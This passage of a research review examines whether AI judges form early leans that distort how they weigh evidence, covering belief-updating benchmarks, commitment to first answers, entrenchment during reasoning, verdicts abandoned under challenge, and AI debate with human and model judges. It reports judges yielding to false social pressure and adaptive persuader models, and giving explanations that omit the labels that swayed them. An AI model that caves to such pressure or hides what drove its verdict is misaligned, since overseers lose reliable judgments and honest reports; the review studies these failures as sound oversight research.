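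Seeing more opposing evidence didn't always make models more accurate. When Xiao and Yu told MiniMax to search for evidence against its leading hypothesis, it opened opposing documents 7 points more often, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points. GLM-5's accuracy rose by 30 points under the same instruction, although what it opened barely changed.

### How far a belief should move

A drop from 90% to 70% after an opposing item may be too small or too large, and a test can tell only if it has a correct value to compare with. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, obtained one from coin flips. A model sees up to 100 flips of a coin with an unknown bias and predicts the next one. If every bias was equally likely at the start, the correct probability of heads is

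(number of heads + 1) / (number of flips + 2)

After six heads and two tails, for instance, it is 7/10, or 70%. The order of the flips makes no difference.

Samanta and colleagues presented the coin flips in two ways. In single-turn delivery, each question came in a fresh prompt that listed all the flips so far. In multi-turn delivery, the flips arrived one at a time in a running conversation, in which the model's turns contained only the word "Noted". Both methods included running totals of heads and tails with the question. To measure belief, the researchers read the probabilities the model assigned to two answer letters and averaged over both ways of matching letters to heads and tails, which cancels a preference for one letter.

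The study tested seven open-weight models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Their predictions usually moved in the right direction, but by the wrong amount. Smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones frequently approached 0% or 100% when the correct value was much more moderate.

The number of flips per message also affected accuracy, especially for small models. With one flip per message, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was off by an average of 26 percentage points. The error was about 15 points with five or ten flips per message, and 18 points with all 100 in one message. So splitting the same evidence into very small pieces can distort a small model's belief, whatever the evidence favours.

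The larger models may overshoot because of the prompt rather than because they misjudge the evidence. The prompt asks for a prediction and allows only one letter in reply. Anyone who thinks heads has a 70% chance should predict heads every time, so a model could hold the right belief and still put nearly all its probability on the letter for heads. Samanta and colleagues acknowledge that their probe does not measure belief directly. Asking for the probability as a number would help settle the question.

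Overshooting, even if it is real, might not come from an early lean, because a model that overweighted every flip equally would also end up too extreme. A test for a coherence shift would compare how far the model's estimate moves after a head and after a tail from the same starting point. After six heads and two tails, another head should raise the estimated probability of heads from 70% to 73%, and a tail should lower it to 64%. A model with a coherence shift would move too far after the head and not far enough after the tail. Samanta and colleagues report average beliefs over whole sequences, which mix the two kinds of move.

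Another of their tasks is closer to what a debate judge does. The model reads a Reddit post about a personal conflict in stages and estimates the probability that the writer was in the wrong. It either receives the facts plainly, with neutral acknowledgements in between, or hears them from a simulated user whom it advises along the way. Models were less inclined to find the user at fault in conversation than when given the plain facts, especially early on, when they had little more than background. When users were at fault, the evidence against them tended to come late. Larger models became less biased as this evidence arrived, but smaller ones tended to stay biased. An early lean did persist here, but it came from talking with one of the parties, and the model's own sympathetic replies remained in the conversation.

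### Why some tests find primacy and others recency

Only Sadhu and colleagues asked models about individual items of evidence. They asked for the direction of each item, in sequence and never in isolation. Bessis and colleagues, Wu, and Xiao and Yu recorded verdicts or ratings of guilt. Samanta and colleagues recorded beliefs and predictions after each stage. The conflicting results therefore concern how conclusions change, and differences in task, delivery and model can explain much of the conflict.

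The task matters because a rating from 1 to 10 can shift by half a point, while a yes or a criminal charge changes only when the model's judgment has shifted far enough. Tasks also differ in how much new evidence they add. In the Polish cases, the second part is a whole side of the case, but in DERELAB a single sentence has to overturn an answer. GPT-5.1 almost never changed a yes in DERELAB, while the closely related GPT-5.2 gave slightly more weight to whatever it read last in the criminal cases. The two models are unlikely to have opposite biases in weighing evidence, so the tasks probably explain most of that difference.

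How evidence is delivered affects what the model can see when it answers. Much of the search agents' primacy could come from leaving documents unopened or from ties between two documents, neither of which can happen when a judge receives every speech in full. Asking for repeated verdicts had different effects in different tests. In DERELAB, models answered at every turn and mostly kept their answer, whereas in the criminal cases the extra rating was followed by more recency. The model could see its earlier answer in both designs, so that alone doesn't determine the direction of the effect.

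Models also differ widely. The recency effect was smaller in GPT-5.2 than in GPT-4o, and thinking mode turned one of the stickiest models in DERELAB into one of the least sticky. Many of these models are now old (GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025 and the BayesBench models from 2024), so the sizes of their effects are a poor guide to current judges. The search agents included much newer models. One of these, GPT-5.6 Sol, still usually gave the wrong name when a wrong document came first, even after it opened a document with the right name.

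## Tests of how a model's earlier answers and reasoning affect its later judgment

In most of the staged tests, the model's earlier answers were still in its input when it judged again. If it kept its verdict, an early lean might have changed how it weighed the later evidence, or the model might simply have repeated its earlier answer.

### When a model can see its first answer

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* separated these explanations by hiding the model's first answer from it in half of the conditions. The main model, Gemma 3 12B, chose between two possible latitudes for a city, and the researchers calculated its confidence from the probabilities it gave to the two answer letters. They then told it which latitude another model had chosen and how accurate that model was, from 50% (chance) to 100%. The researchers had invented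 this other model, which let them make its advice agree with Gemma's first answer, oppose it or stay blank. Gemma then gave a final answer while seeing either its first answer or a placeholder, and the researchers measured its confidence again.

Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. When the advice opposed that answer, the rates were 85.0% and 39.2%. Seeing the answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it by about 21 percentage points, although it gave Gemma no new information.

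Anchoring on any answer in the prompt doesn't explain this. When the researchers attributed the first answer to another model, Gemma chose differently 33.2% of the time when that answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, an insignificant difference. Simple copying doesn't explain it either. In a simpler task, picking the even number out of two, the researchers sometimes replaced Gemma's first answer with the wrong one. Gemma abandoned the planted answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its real one.

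The adviser's stated accuracy gives the advice a known likelihood ratio, so the researchers could calculate how far Gemma's confidence should have moved. For example, if Gemma is 80% confident and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, the likelihood ratio of 3/7 should lower its confidence to 63%, a fall of 17 points. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma's confidence moved on average 2.58 times as far as it should have after opposing advice, which in this example would lower it to 37% and change its answer. After supporting advice, it moved only 1.095 times as far as it should have.

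A coherence shift would have the opposite effect, making the models give opposing advice too little weight. The researchers conclude that the models showed no confirmation bias under these conditions. But Gemma may have been deferring to the adviser rather than weighing evidence. An adviser no better than a coin flip provides no evidence, yet when such an adviser disagreed, Gemma usually gave up its hidden answer unless its initial confidence was above 77%. A debate judge reads arguments, which it may treat differently from a bare opinion.

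Comparing the visible and hidden conditions comes closer to a test of coherence shifting, because only the commitment differs. If the commitment made Gemma discount opposing advice, that advice should have had less effect when the first answer was visible. Two analyses that account for the general boost from seeing the answer give conflicting results. In one, opposing advice had 2.0 times the correct effect when the answer was visible and 2.58 times when it was hidden, which is consistent with discounting. In the other, a regression, opposing advice lowered confidence more when the answer was visible (58 points) than when it was hidden (41 points). Most of Gemma's stickiness therefore seems to come from a boost to its own answer rather than from discounting opposing advice.

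The two errors also partly offset each other. After opposing advice, Gemma was about 30 points underconfident when its first answer was hidden, but only 9 points overconfident when that answer was visible. A test that always left the answer visible would have made Gemma look much better calibrated than it was. GPT-4o and o1-preview were also more likely to keep their first answer when it was visible, but all these models date from 2024 or early 2025.

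### Verdicts on other cases

A judge may also see its verdicts on other cases, because developers often run many items through one conversation to save money. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested whether those verdicts affect the next one. Eleven models answered yes-or-no questions about whether a piece of code was ready for use, a comment was appropriate or a meal was healthy. They saw each test item either alone or after a history of 5 to 50 other items with their answers. The answers in each history were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split.

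The history of earlier items had a small average effect on verdicts (d = −0.17, or about a sixth of a standard deviation). The effect was twice as large (d = −0.34) on items where the model was most uncertain without a history. A history of five items had as much effect as one of fifty.

The direction of the effect is less clear. The scores imply that every kind of history made the models more lenient, although Temkit describes the effect as conformity, with models following the majority of the earlier verdicts. The score measures the change in the probability of the history's majority answer, so a negative value means a move away from the majority. For balanced histories, it measures the change in the probability of "no". On this definition, the probability of "no" fell by 11 points after mostly negative histories and by 10 points after balanced ones, while the probability of "yes" rose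 by 5 points after mostly positive ones. A mostly negative history therefore increased leniency about twice as much as a mostly positive one. Temkit's individual examples fit this reading. GPT-4.1 Nano rejected an angry customer's demand for a refund in all ten trials without a history, but accepted the same comment in all ten trials after seeing ten mostly negative verdicts.

Two follow-up experiments don't settle the matter. In the first, five negative verdicts had the same effect whether they came at the start of a history of fifty, at the end, or spread throughout. But the remaining 45 verdicts were balanced, and balanced histories shift verdicts by almost as much on their own, so the five may have added little. In the second, models judged 21 items in a single conversation, with good items first, then borderline ones, then bad ones. The share of "no" answers rose from 7% to 100%, which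 Temkit attributes to a self-reinforcing history. An accurate judge would produce much the same pattern, because the items got worse.

This effect, in either direction, is carry-over between cases and not a coherence shift. A verdict on one meal is no evidence about the next, and the judge has no lean on the new meal until it reads about it. The history can change the judge's standard, or its general readiness to say yes, without changing how much weight it gives each merit and flaw of the new item. Holyoak and Simon's students carried over something more specific, their rating of an analogy that reappeared in the second case.

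Carry-over could still start a coherence shift. A judge that has become more lenient might favour a borderline item from the first line, and that lean could affect how it reads the rest. An experiment on coherence shifting should therefore give each case a fresh context.

### Beliefs that drift as a model reasons

A model that reasons before its verdict could entrench an early lean without anyone else's help. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, measured this using the principle that a well-calibrated reasoner cannot predict the direction of its own updates. They recorded beliefs before and after reasoning on many questions and fitted a straight line:

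change in belief = M × prior belief + constant + error

The slope M is the Martingale Score, named after a mathematical process whose expected next value equals its present value. Suppose a model starts at 20%, 50% and 80% on three questions and ends at 15%, 50% and 85%. Its beliefs change by −5, 0 and +5 points. The change rises by 10 points as the starting belief rises by 60, so M is 10/60, or about 0.17. If the model were instead equally likely to move up or down by the same amount from each starting belief, such as from 80% to 95% or 65%, the average change would be zero at every starting belief, and M would be zero.

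The experiments used forecasting questions, contested opinions from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and decisions about whether a conference should accept a paper, given its abstract, the reviews and the authors' replies. Six models either reasoned step by step (chain of thought) or debated a copy of themselves. Each model was tested with no system prompt, with a prompt to think critically, and with a prompt to argue only for its existing belief. Each combination of task and method therefore has 18 scores, one for each model and prompt condition. Each score describes the drift in a single step of reasoning.

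| Task | Chain of thought: average M | Scores above zero | Self-debate: average M | Scores above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.04 | 18 of 18 | −0.01 | 6 of 18 |
| Contested opinions | 0.10 | 18 of 18 | 0.07 | 17 of 18 |
| Paper review | 0.06 | 15 of 18 | 0.14 | 18 of 18 |

With chain of thought, 51 of the 54 scores were positive. None of the self-debate scores on forecasting differed significantly from zero, and He and colleagues conclude that debate reduces entrenchment overall. But on paper review, the task most like judging, the average score was more than twice as high with self-debate as with chain of thought. At a score of 0.14, the gap between a paper that starts at 80% and one that starts at 20% widens by about 8 points per step.

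The three negative chain-of-thought scores are puzzling because they all came from paper review with the prompt to argue only for the existing belief, a prompt that should have produced the most entrenchment. Perhaps the models began so close to 0% or 100% that their beliefs could only move back towards the middle.

A model can get a positive score even if it weighs evidence without bias. Suppose a model's information justifies forecasts of 80% on one question and 20% on another, but it starts cautiously at 65% and 35% and reaches the right figures by reasoning. Its updates are perfectly predictable from its starting forecasts, and M is 1, even though the reasoning only improved the forecasts.

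Accuracy helps to distinguish corrected underconfidence from harmful entrenchment. On forecasting questions, set-ups with scores further from zero had less accurate forecasts. With chain of thought, the fitted line is slightly better than always answering 50% at a score of zero and slightly worse at a score of 0.04. Corrected underconfidence alone would not produce this pattern. However, the comparison is between whole set-ups, including those that prompted the model to argue only one side. Across individual updates, the models moved slightly closer to the truth on average. In paper review, He and colleagues found no such link with accuracy, possibly because acceptance decisions are themselves unreliable.

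Noisy measurement also makes updates predictable, but usually in the other direction. If the first rating of a belief is too high by chance, the second will probably be lower, and the model will seem to have moved against its lean. If true beliefs have a standard deviation of 20 points across questions and the first rating has an independent error with a standard deviation of 10 points, a perfectly calibrated reasoner would score −0.2. Random error of this kind would therefore make entrenchment look weaker than it is.

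However, the way He and colleagues rated beliefs could create this pattern. They gave GPT-4o the full list of a model's reasoning steps and asked it to fill in a probability after each one, using only the steps up to that point and its independent assessment. The scores describe how GPT-4o's opinion changes as it reads another model's reasoning, and GPT-4o could see how that reasoning ended. Suppose a fair process starts at 50% and ends at 70% or 30% equally often. If the ending influences GPT-4o's first rating, so that it records 55% when the process ends at 70% and 45% when it ends at 30%, every update will go in the direction of the recorded lean.

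GPT-4o's ratings correlated with those of two people and three other models at between 0.72 and 0.88. He et al. conclude that rater bias is very unlikely to explain their results. But the people and the other models did the same task as GPT-4o, so seeing the later steps could have biased their ratings in the same way. Rating each stage in a fresh context, without the later steps, would prevent this.

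Even a trustworthy positive score would not show a coherence shift, because the models received no outside evidence while they reasoned and the ratings cover beliefs, not individual arguments. In paper review, for example, nobody measured whether a model that leaned towards acceptance then underrated a reviewer's objection.

Rarely changing course might be another sign of entrenchment. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested small Qwen and Llama models on crossword clues, maths problems and sliding-block puzzles. Only about 6.3% of more than a million reasoning traces contained a clear change of strategy, and those traces were generally less accurate. Since these models' spontaneous changes seldom helped, keeping to a first approach is not necessarily a bias. Prompting a model to reconsider when it was uncertain worked better, raising accuracy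 on one set of maths problems by 8.4 percentage points. The count included only changes with an explicit cue in the text, and a model can change its strategy without changing its answer.

### Verdicts that give way when challenged

Recent studies have found that AI judges give up their verdicts too easily. This is the opposite of what we would expect if they underrated evidence against their early lean.

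*Jagged Judges* (2026), by researchers at Meta, tested nine judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 14 tasks, such as detecting unsafe answers, toxic comments and AI-written text. Repeating a request, adding random characters to the prompt or reordering the arguments changed only 2% to 9% of verdicts, depending on the judge. Challenging the verdict over ten turns changed far more. Averaged over the judges, expressing mild doubt changed 10% to 45% of verdicts, depending on the task, and falsely reporting that other reviewers disagreed changed 19% to 71%.

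Verdicts changed most often, 62% to 91% of the time depending on the task, when a second model adapted its arguments to the judge's replies. These figures presumably count a verdict as changed if any of the three persuader models succeeded, because on average only about half of the verdicts differed from the original after the tenth turn.

The researchers chose difficult items, which raises some of these rates. On an unfiltered sample from one safety task, the share of verdicts changed by the fixed challenges was 5 to 13 percentage points lower, but the adaptive persuader changed about the same share as on the difficult items. Verdicts were most likely to change on items where the nine judges initially disagreed.

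Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, had two older judges, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, compare 100 pairs of answers. On an exact repeat, 2 of 200 verdicts changed, and none changed after a neutral request to reconsider. When a challenge favoured the answer the judge had rejected, 49% changed. Appeals to expert authority changed the most verdicts, at 74%.

In a second experiment, the challenge favoured one of the answers regardless of the judge's verdict, and 19.4% of verdicts changed. This rate was unsurprisingly lower than in the first experiment, because some of the challenges agreed with the judge. But verdicts did not, on balance, move towards the favoured answer, so some judges must have abandoned a verdict that the challenge supported. This looks more like general instability than persuasion, which is hard to reconcile with the first experiment, where many verdicts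 moved to the answer the challenge favoured.

Most of the changes were for the worse. In *Jagged Judges*, 56% to 63% of the changes under fixed challenges moved away from the correct label, as did 70% of those under the adaptive persuader. Dutta and Moharir found that 64% of changes were harmful, measured against human preferences.

These shares depend heavily on how often the judge was right at first. If a judge is right 68% of the time and reverses its verdicts at random, 68% of the reversals will be harmful. Dutta and Moharir's judges initially agreed with the human preference on 68% of pairs. When challenged, they changed 45% of their correct verdicts and 54% of their incorrect ones, so incorrect verdicts were slightly more likely to change. The challenges still did more harm than good because most of the initial verdicts were correct.

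Such reversals are strong evidence against the idea that judges defend a verdict against any challenge, but weaker evidence against coherence shifting. The challenges came after the verdict, and many added social pressure but no new information about the answers. A judge could underrate the evidence against its lean while reading a case and still defer to someone who objects afterward. The change-of-mind study found a similar combination: Gemma tended to keep its own answer when that answer was visible, but was also too easily swayed by an adviser.

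The reversals could also be shallow. Dutta and Moharir challenged the same verdicts three times in a row, first expressing doubt, then appealing to authority, then offering reasons. After the first challenge, 10% of verdicts differed from the original, rising to 39% after the second and falling to 19% after the third. A judge that had re-evaluated the answers would have little reason to return so readily to its first verdict. To test whether a challenge changes how a judge weighs evidence, an experimenter would have to ask it to rate the individual merits and flaws again after it changes its verdict.

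### What written reasons and activations reveal

A coherence shift might show up in a judge's explanations. Dutta and Moharir found that after a judge reversed its verdict, its new explanation had an average overlap of only 0.23 with the original. They interpret this as rationalisation after the fact. But a new verdict needs new reasons however the judge reached it. A useful comparison would be the overlap between two explanations of an unchanged verdict.

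*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that explanations are incomplete. The researchers attached irrelevant labels to pairs of answers, such as a date of 1950 for one and 2025 for the other, and then swapped them. The answers stayed the same, so any systematic difference between the runs must come from the labels. They then checked whether the judge's explanation mentioned the labels.

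On creative writing, swapping the dates changed how often Claude 3 Haiku chose the first answer by 71 percentage points. For GPT-4o, the change was 16 points on creative writing and 30 on factual questions. Neither model's explanations mentioned the dates in these tests. The main exceptions were on factual questions, where Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 235B mentioned the dates in 46% and 57% of their explanations, but their choices still shifted by 37 and 32 points.

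The judges had to give their choice before their reason, so the explanation could not have contributed to the verdict. Reasoning written before a verdict may be more informative. Still, a judge that doesn't mention a date that changed its choice might also not mention an early lean. Marioriyad and colleagues' results are a good reason to compare ratings of the evidence directly, as with human jurors, instead of asking judges whether their opinion affected how they read the evidence.

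Internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text, might reveal a verdict before the model writes it. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and researchers can alter the activations partway up to see whether the output changes. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) did this with 41 open-weight judges, copying in activations from a run on a changed version of the input. The earliest layer at which this reliably reversed the verdict was a median of 58% of the way up the stack. They could read the verdict directly from the activations only at about 91%. When judges scored a single answer against a rubric instead of comparing two, the decision formed later, at 90% to 100%.

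These percentages describe progress through the model's layers, not through the evidence. Mukherjee and Sitaram read the activations just before the judge gave its verdict, when both answers were already in its prompt, so their results can't show whether it had favoured one answer before reading the other. They do show that a direct read-out can miss information that already determines the output. An experimenter who used a direct read-out to track a judge's lean after each speech could therefore conclude that it has none when it does. Reading the first token too soon can cause the opposite error, showing an early lean that the judge doesn't have.

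Activations can also contain useful information that the verdict does not reflect. On a set of answer pairs designed to make the worse answer look better, the judges agreed with human labels only 45.6% of the time. Mukherjee and Sitaram trained a small classifier on the activations, and it reached 84.6%. Much of that accuracy came from superficial features, since always choosing the shorter answer scores 79.9% on this set. After they removed the influence of length and eight other superficial features, the classifier still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% when they trained it on shuffled labels.

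Mukherjee and Sitaram stress that they have not shown that the judges used this information. A judge might represent a flaw internally but give it little weight, or the classifier might detect something that plays no part in the judge's decision. To study coherence shifting, researchers could train a similar classifier to estimate how strongly a speech supports one side, then apply it to the same speech alone and after an early lean in each direction. If its estimates stayed the same while the judge's ratings changed, the lean probably affects how the judge uses the evidence rather than how the judge represents it.

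## Debate experiments with human and model judges

In a debate, an advocate who is trying to win argues against the judge's early lean before the judge gives a verdict. If judges underrate evidence against their lean, debate should often fail to correct the ones who start out wrong.

The first successful experiments gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues let debaters read a text hidden from the judge, and judges did better with debate than with consultancy. Using a similar set-up in 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between strong models helped both people and weaker models to judge, and that more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate. Stronger consultants made them less accurate, because judges agreed with them more often whether or not they were right. When Zachary Kenton and colleagues tried tasks with no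 hidden text that year, debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer alone. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* that this research largely ignored what judges believed beforehand.

### People who start out wrong

Carro and colleagues measured those beliefs in their 2026 study. They chose ten scientific and technical topics that few people know well, and wrote a true and a false general claim about each. Every topic also had ten pairs of specific statements for the debaters to argue over. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it funded exploratory research in that decade and then gave up. Anyone who thinks nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft should favour the false statement.

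One study analysed 507 people in five experiments. Participants chose a general claim, then a specific statement, and rated their confidence in the statement from 0 to 100. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and answered again. In the main experiment, 92 people judged a debate alone, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028). Among 80 people who questioned a consultant instead, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Yet confidence rose by 16 points with the consultant and 10 points with the debate.

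The true benefit of debate is probably smaller than 16 points. People in the study averaged 48.5% accuracy before reading anything, so the group of 92 started unusually low. Two other groups, totaling 232 people, also answered after reading a debate and before discussing it. Their accuracy rose by 11.0 and 3.8 points, and neither rise was significant. Across all 324 people, the gain was about 10 points.

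A false general belief doesn't seem to have made people resist the honest debater. Of the 45 people in the main experiment who held one, 36 also started with the false specific statement, and 13 of these (36%) switched to the true one. Of the 47 with a true general belief, 18 started with the false statement and 6 (33%) switched. If people discounted arguments that conflicted with their general belief, the first group should have switched less often. But with so few people, a moderate difference could easily go unnoticed.

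After a debate, more confident answers were more likely to be correct. In data pooled from the main experiment and from judges who also discussed the debate, 61.3% of all answers were correct, compared with 74.0% of those with a confidence of at least 75. People who started with low confidence improved by about four points more than the rest, but the difference was not significant. In another experiment, 89 people read a debate on one pair of statements and then answered a question about a different pair on the same topic. They scored 58.4%, too close to chance to show that a correction carries over to related questions.

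### Judges with opposed beliefs, and overseers who know the AI's answer

Rahman and colleagues recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims about the disease. Two copies of GPT-4o debated each claim for three rounds, and the judge could question them. Accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% in the mainstream group and from 62.0% to 69.0% among the sceptics. The groups were almost equally accurate before the debates, so their general outlook was evidently a poor predictor of which answer they favoured on a typical claim. Their similar gains therefore don't establish that debate works whatever the judge believes.

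The judge's first answer is a better measure of the lean. When a lone consultant argued against that answer, people changed it in 133 of 223 sessions (60%). They changed it 75% of the time when the consultant was right and 51% when the consultant was wrong. These rates look more like deference than the resistance that Rahman and colleagues write was often triggered by disagreement. In debates, where the first answer also had a defender, people changed it only about a quarter of the time.

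People who started with at least 70% confidence in a wrong answer abandoned it in 33% of debates, compared with 62% for those who started below 40%.

A human overseer often knows which answer the AI favours, which can itself create a lean. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had 106 freelancers answer 48 two-choice questions on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. They saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. On average, the research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. This happened even in a group that earned $15 for each correct answer.

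Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, suggesting that people grew more confident whenever they found support for any part of GPT-4's reasoning. Alternatively, web searches may mislead non-experts on the same questions that GPT-4 got wrong. It would help to compare these people with others who researched those questions without seeing an answer. Ten people did research without any AI help and scored 73%, about the same as everyone else, but that figure covers all the questions, not just the ones GPT-4 got wrong.

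In an earlier experiment by the same team, 192 people questioned GPT-3.5 about four problems, and half first read arguments for both answers. The arguments did not significantly improve overall accuracy. However, people who had read them moved less towards the model's preferred answer (1.07 in log odds, compared with 1.60) and were more often right when that answer was wrong. They read the opposing argument before talking to the model, whereas the freelancers looked for evidence after seeing a model's answer. An early lean would produce this contrast, but the experiments also differed in the model, the time allowed and the source of the evidence.

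### Why a wrong belief can survive a debate

A judge may still be wrong after a debate because it distorted the arguments, because it weighed them fairly against a strong prior belief, or because the arguments were weak. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) adds log odds for debates with independent evidence, so a low total can come from either the prior or the arguments.

Suppose three judges each favour the wrong answer. The table shows each debate's true strength, as a likelihood ratio in favour of the truth, and the ratio each judge used.

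| Reason the judge stays wrong | Probability of the truth before | Fair ratio | Ratio used | Probability of the truth after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong prior | 10% | 6 | 6 | 40% |
| Weak arguments | 30% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 39% |
| Distortion | 30% | 6 | 1.5 | 39% |

All three judges give the wrong verdict both before and after the debate, so verdicts alone don't distinguish them. Recording probabilities would identify the judge with the strong prior, because its odds rose sixfold. It would not distinguish the judge that heard weak arguments from the one that distorted the evidence, because the odds rose by half for both. The distorting judge would have reached 72% if it had weighed the debate fairly, but we can know this only by measuring how strong the speeches look to a judge with no lean, as in the speech-by-speech rating test.

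The confident people in the COVID-19 study could belong in any row of the table. Someone who is 90% sure should need stronger evidence to change sides than someone who is 60% sure. The participants' starting confidence may have been unjustified, but they would have made that error before the debate, not while weighing the arguments.

Giving the same debates to judges with opposite beliefs is more informative because it holds the arguments constant. If each argument has a fixed weight, fair judges should all shift their beliefs in the same direction, whatever they believed at first.

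### Model judges with planted beliefs

Carro and colleagues ran this comparison with models, first testing judges with no assigned belief. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.85% to 90.40% after the debate (p = .044), while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26% to 78.95% (p = .068). GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash showed no significant change. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

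The larger models already answered most questions correctly, which left few wrong beliefs to correct. The team therefore planted beliefs by putting either the true or the false general claim in the system prompt as the judge's own opinion. The table shows accuracy on the specific statements before and after the debate.

| Judge | True belief planted | False belief planted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
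| GPT-5.2 | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 89.9% → 94.9% | 17.7% → 26.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.0% → 100% | 6.1% → 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% |

The same debates moved GPT-5.2 towards the truth when it held a true belief and away from the truth when it held a false one, and both changes were large (p < .001 before correction for multiple tests). Claude moved the same way, but by amounts that could be chance. A coherence shift can produce these opposite movements, but weak arguments and a strong prior cannot if the judge gives each argument a fixed weight.

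However, the design allows two other explanations. First, each debater had to base its case on one of the general claims. In the debate about supersonic flight, the debater for the false statement argued that "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." This argument is good for a judge that believes no such aircraft exists, but worthless for one that knows Concorde flew. Jern and colleagues showed that careful reasoners can reach diverging views in this situation, where a background belief affects what the evidence means.

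Second, the instructions changed between the two answers. Only the prompt after the debate required judges to take their stated belief into account and ignore their general knowledge, although it also let them revise the belief for strong enough reasons. GPT-5.2's general knowledge includes the fact that Concorde flew, so ignoring it would make a judge with the false belief less accurate, even if it read every speech fairly. A simple control would be to ask the final question with the same instructions but without the debate. If the answers moved just as far, the instructions would explain the shift.

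GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro became more accurate whether they held the true belief or the false one, so not all model judges became entrenched in this task. Claude could also be moved when it heard a single consultant. Its accuracy fell from 92% to 75% with the true belief and rose from 11% to 21% with the false one. Like the people in the COVID-19 study, it was more easily persuaded by an opponent when nobody was defending its own side.

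Judges' stated confidence also gives mixed support for coherence shifting. In all five of the larger models, judges with planted beliefs became less confident after the debate, even where their answers had moved further towards the belief. The students in the Quest case, by contrast, ended up highly confident. Among the smaller models, Qwen2.5-7B showed the human pattern. With a false belief planted by the strongest method, its accuracy fell from 30.7% to 4.1% while its confidence rose from 93.2 to 98.3.

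Models' confidence was also a worse guide to correctness than people's. In panels of judges, confidence was 10.0 points higher for answers that matched the planted belief, but only 3.5 points higher for correct answers. A developer who kept only the most confident verdicts from judges with a false belief would therefore tend to keep the wrong ones.

### Speaking first and speaking last

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) found that the second speaker had an advantage in sequential debates. Four models debated 145 moral dilemmas and contested questions, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. Each of the six pairings produced 290 debates, and in five pairings the second speaker won significantly more than half. If the first speech set a lean that changed how the judge weighed everything after it, the first speaker should have had the advantage.

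The second speaker can answer all of its opponent's speeches, but the opponent can't answer the second speaker's last one. The second speaker may therefore win by making better arguments, even if the judge is unbiased. The way the models chose sides may also have helped it. Before each debate, one model read a description of a judge whose views conflicted with its own, and then picked a side. It often picked the side this judge would favor, although the real judge had instructions to be objective. Carro and colleagues also found that models are less persuasive when they argue against their own beliefs. If the model that picked its side also spoke first, the second speaker often faced an opponent with this disadvantage.

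The judge tended to reach the same conclusion regardless of who spoke. In sequential debates, on average, about 86% of its verdicts on each question favoured the same side. The team suggests that the judge's prior beliefs were largely responsible, but they didn't measure those beliefs, and one side of a moral dilemma may be easier to defend.

Simultaneous debates give a cleaner test of order, because an experimenter can swap the two speeches in each round without changing their wording. In the 2026 study by Carro and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B with no planted belief was right 83.3% of the time when the true side came first and 42.4% when it came second. For Gemma-3-4B, the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. Both models chose the first side about 70% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4, tested with planted beliefs, showed no significant order effect. Either a lean formed on the first speech or a simple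 preference for the first position would explain the smaller models' results.

There is less evidence about people. Liu and colleagues had 369 people judge debates about detective stories in which one side used a rhetorical trick, such as jargon, fallacies or extra length. The tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them. This may overstate their usual effect, because the team kept only debates in which the trick had moved at least one of six model judges towards the side that used it and had moved none away.

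One trick, anchoring, changed where a debater placed information it had already introduced. It moved verdicts by 9.2 points (95% interval −2.4 to 20.4). The opening speeches were the same with and without the trick, so even a clear effect would not have shown how a strong opening affects the verdict. The same side also opened every debate on a given story, which makes it hard to separate the effect of speaking first from the strength of that side's case.

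### Panels of judges and second rounds

Other judges can also challenge a judge's lean. Carro and colleagues formed panels of three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with a mixture of planted beliefs. Each judge read the debate, gave a verdict and then discussed it with the others over three rounds.

In the three-judge panels, the debate moved judges towards their planted beliefs, and the discussion that followed more than reversed this shift. Among judges with a true belief, accuracy rose from 91.2% to 97.1% after the debate, then fell to 84.7% after the discussion. Among those with a false belief, it fell from 10.9% to 3.9%, then rose to 15.3%. Judges in the minority changed their verdict 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for those in the majority, so being outnumbered seems to have mattered a great deal. When the panel had to reach a consensus, 53.8% of minority judges gave in to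 the majority, and the panels' accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%.

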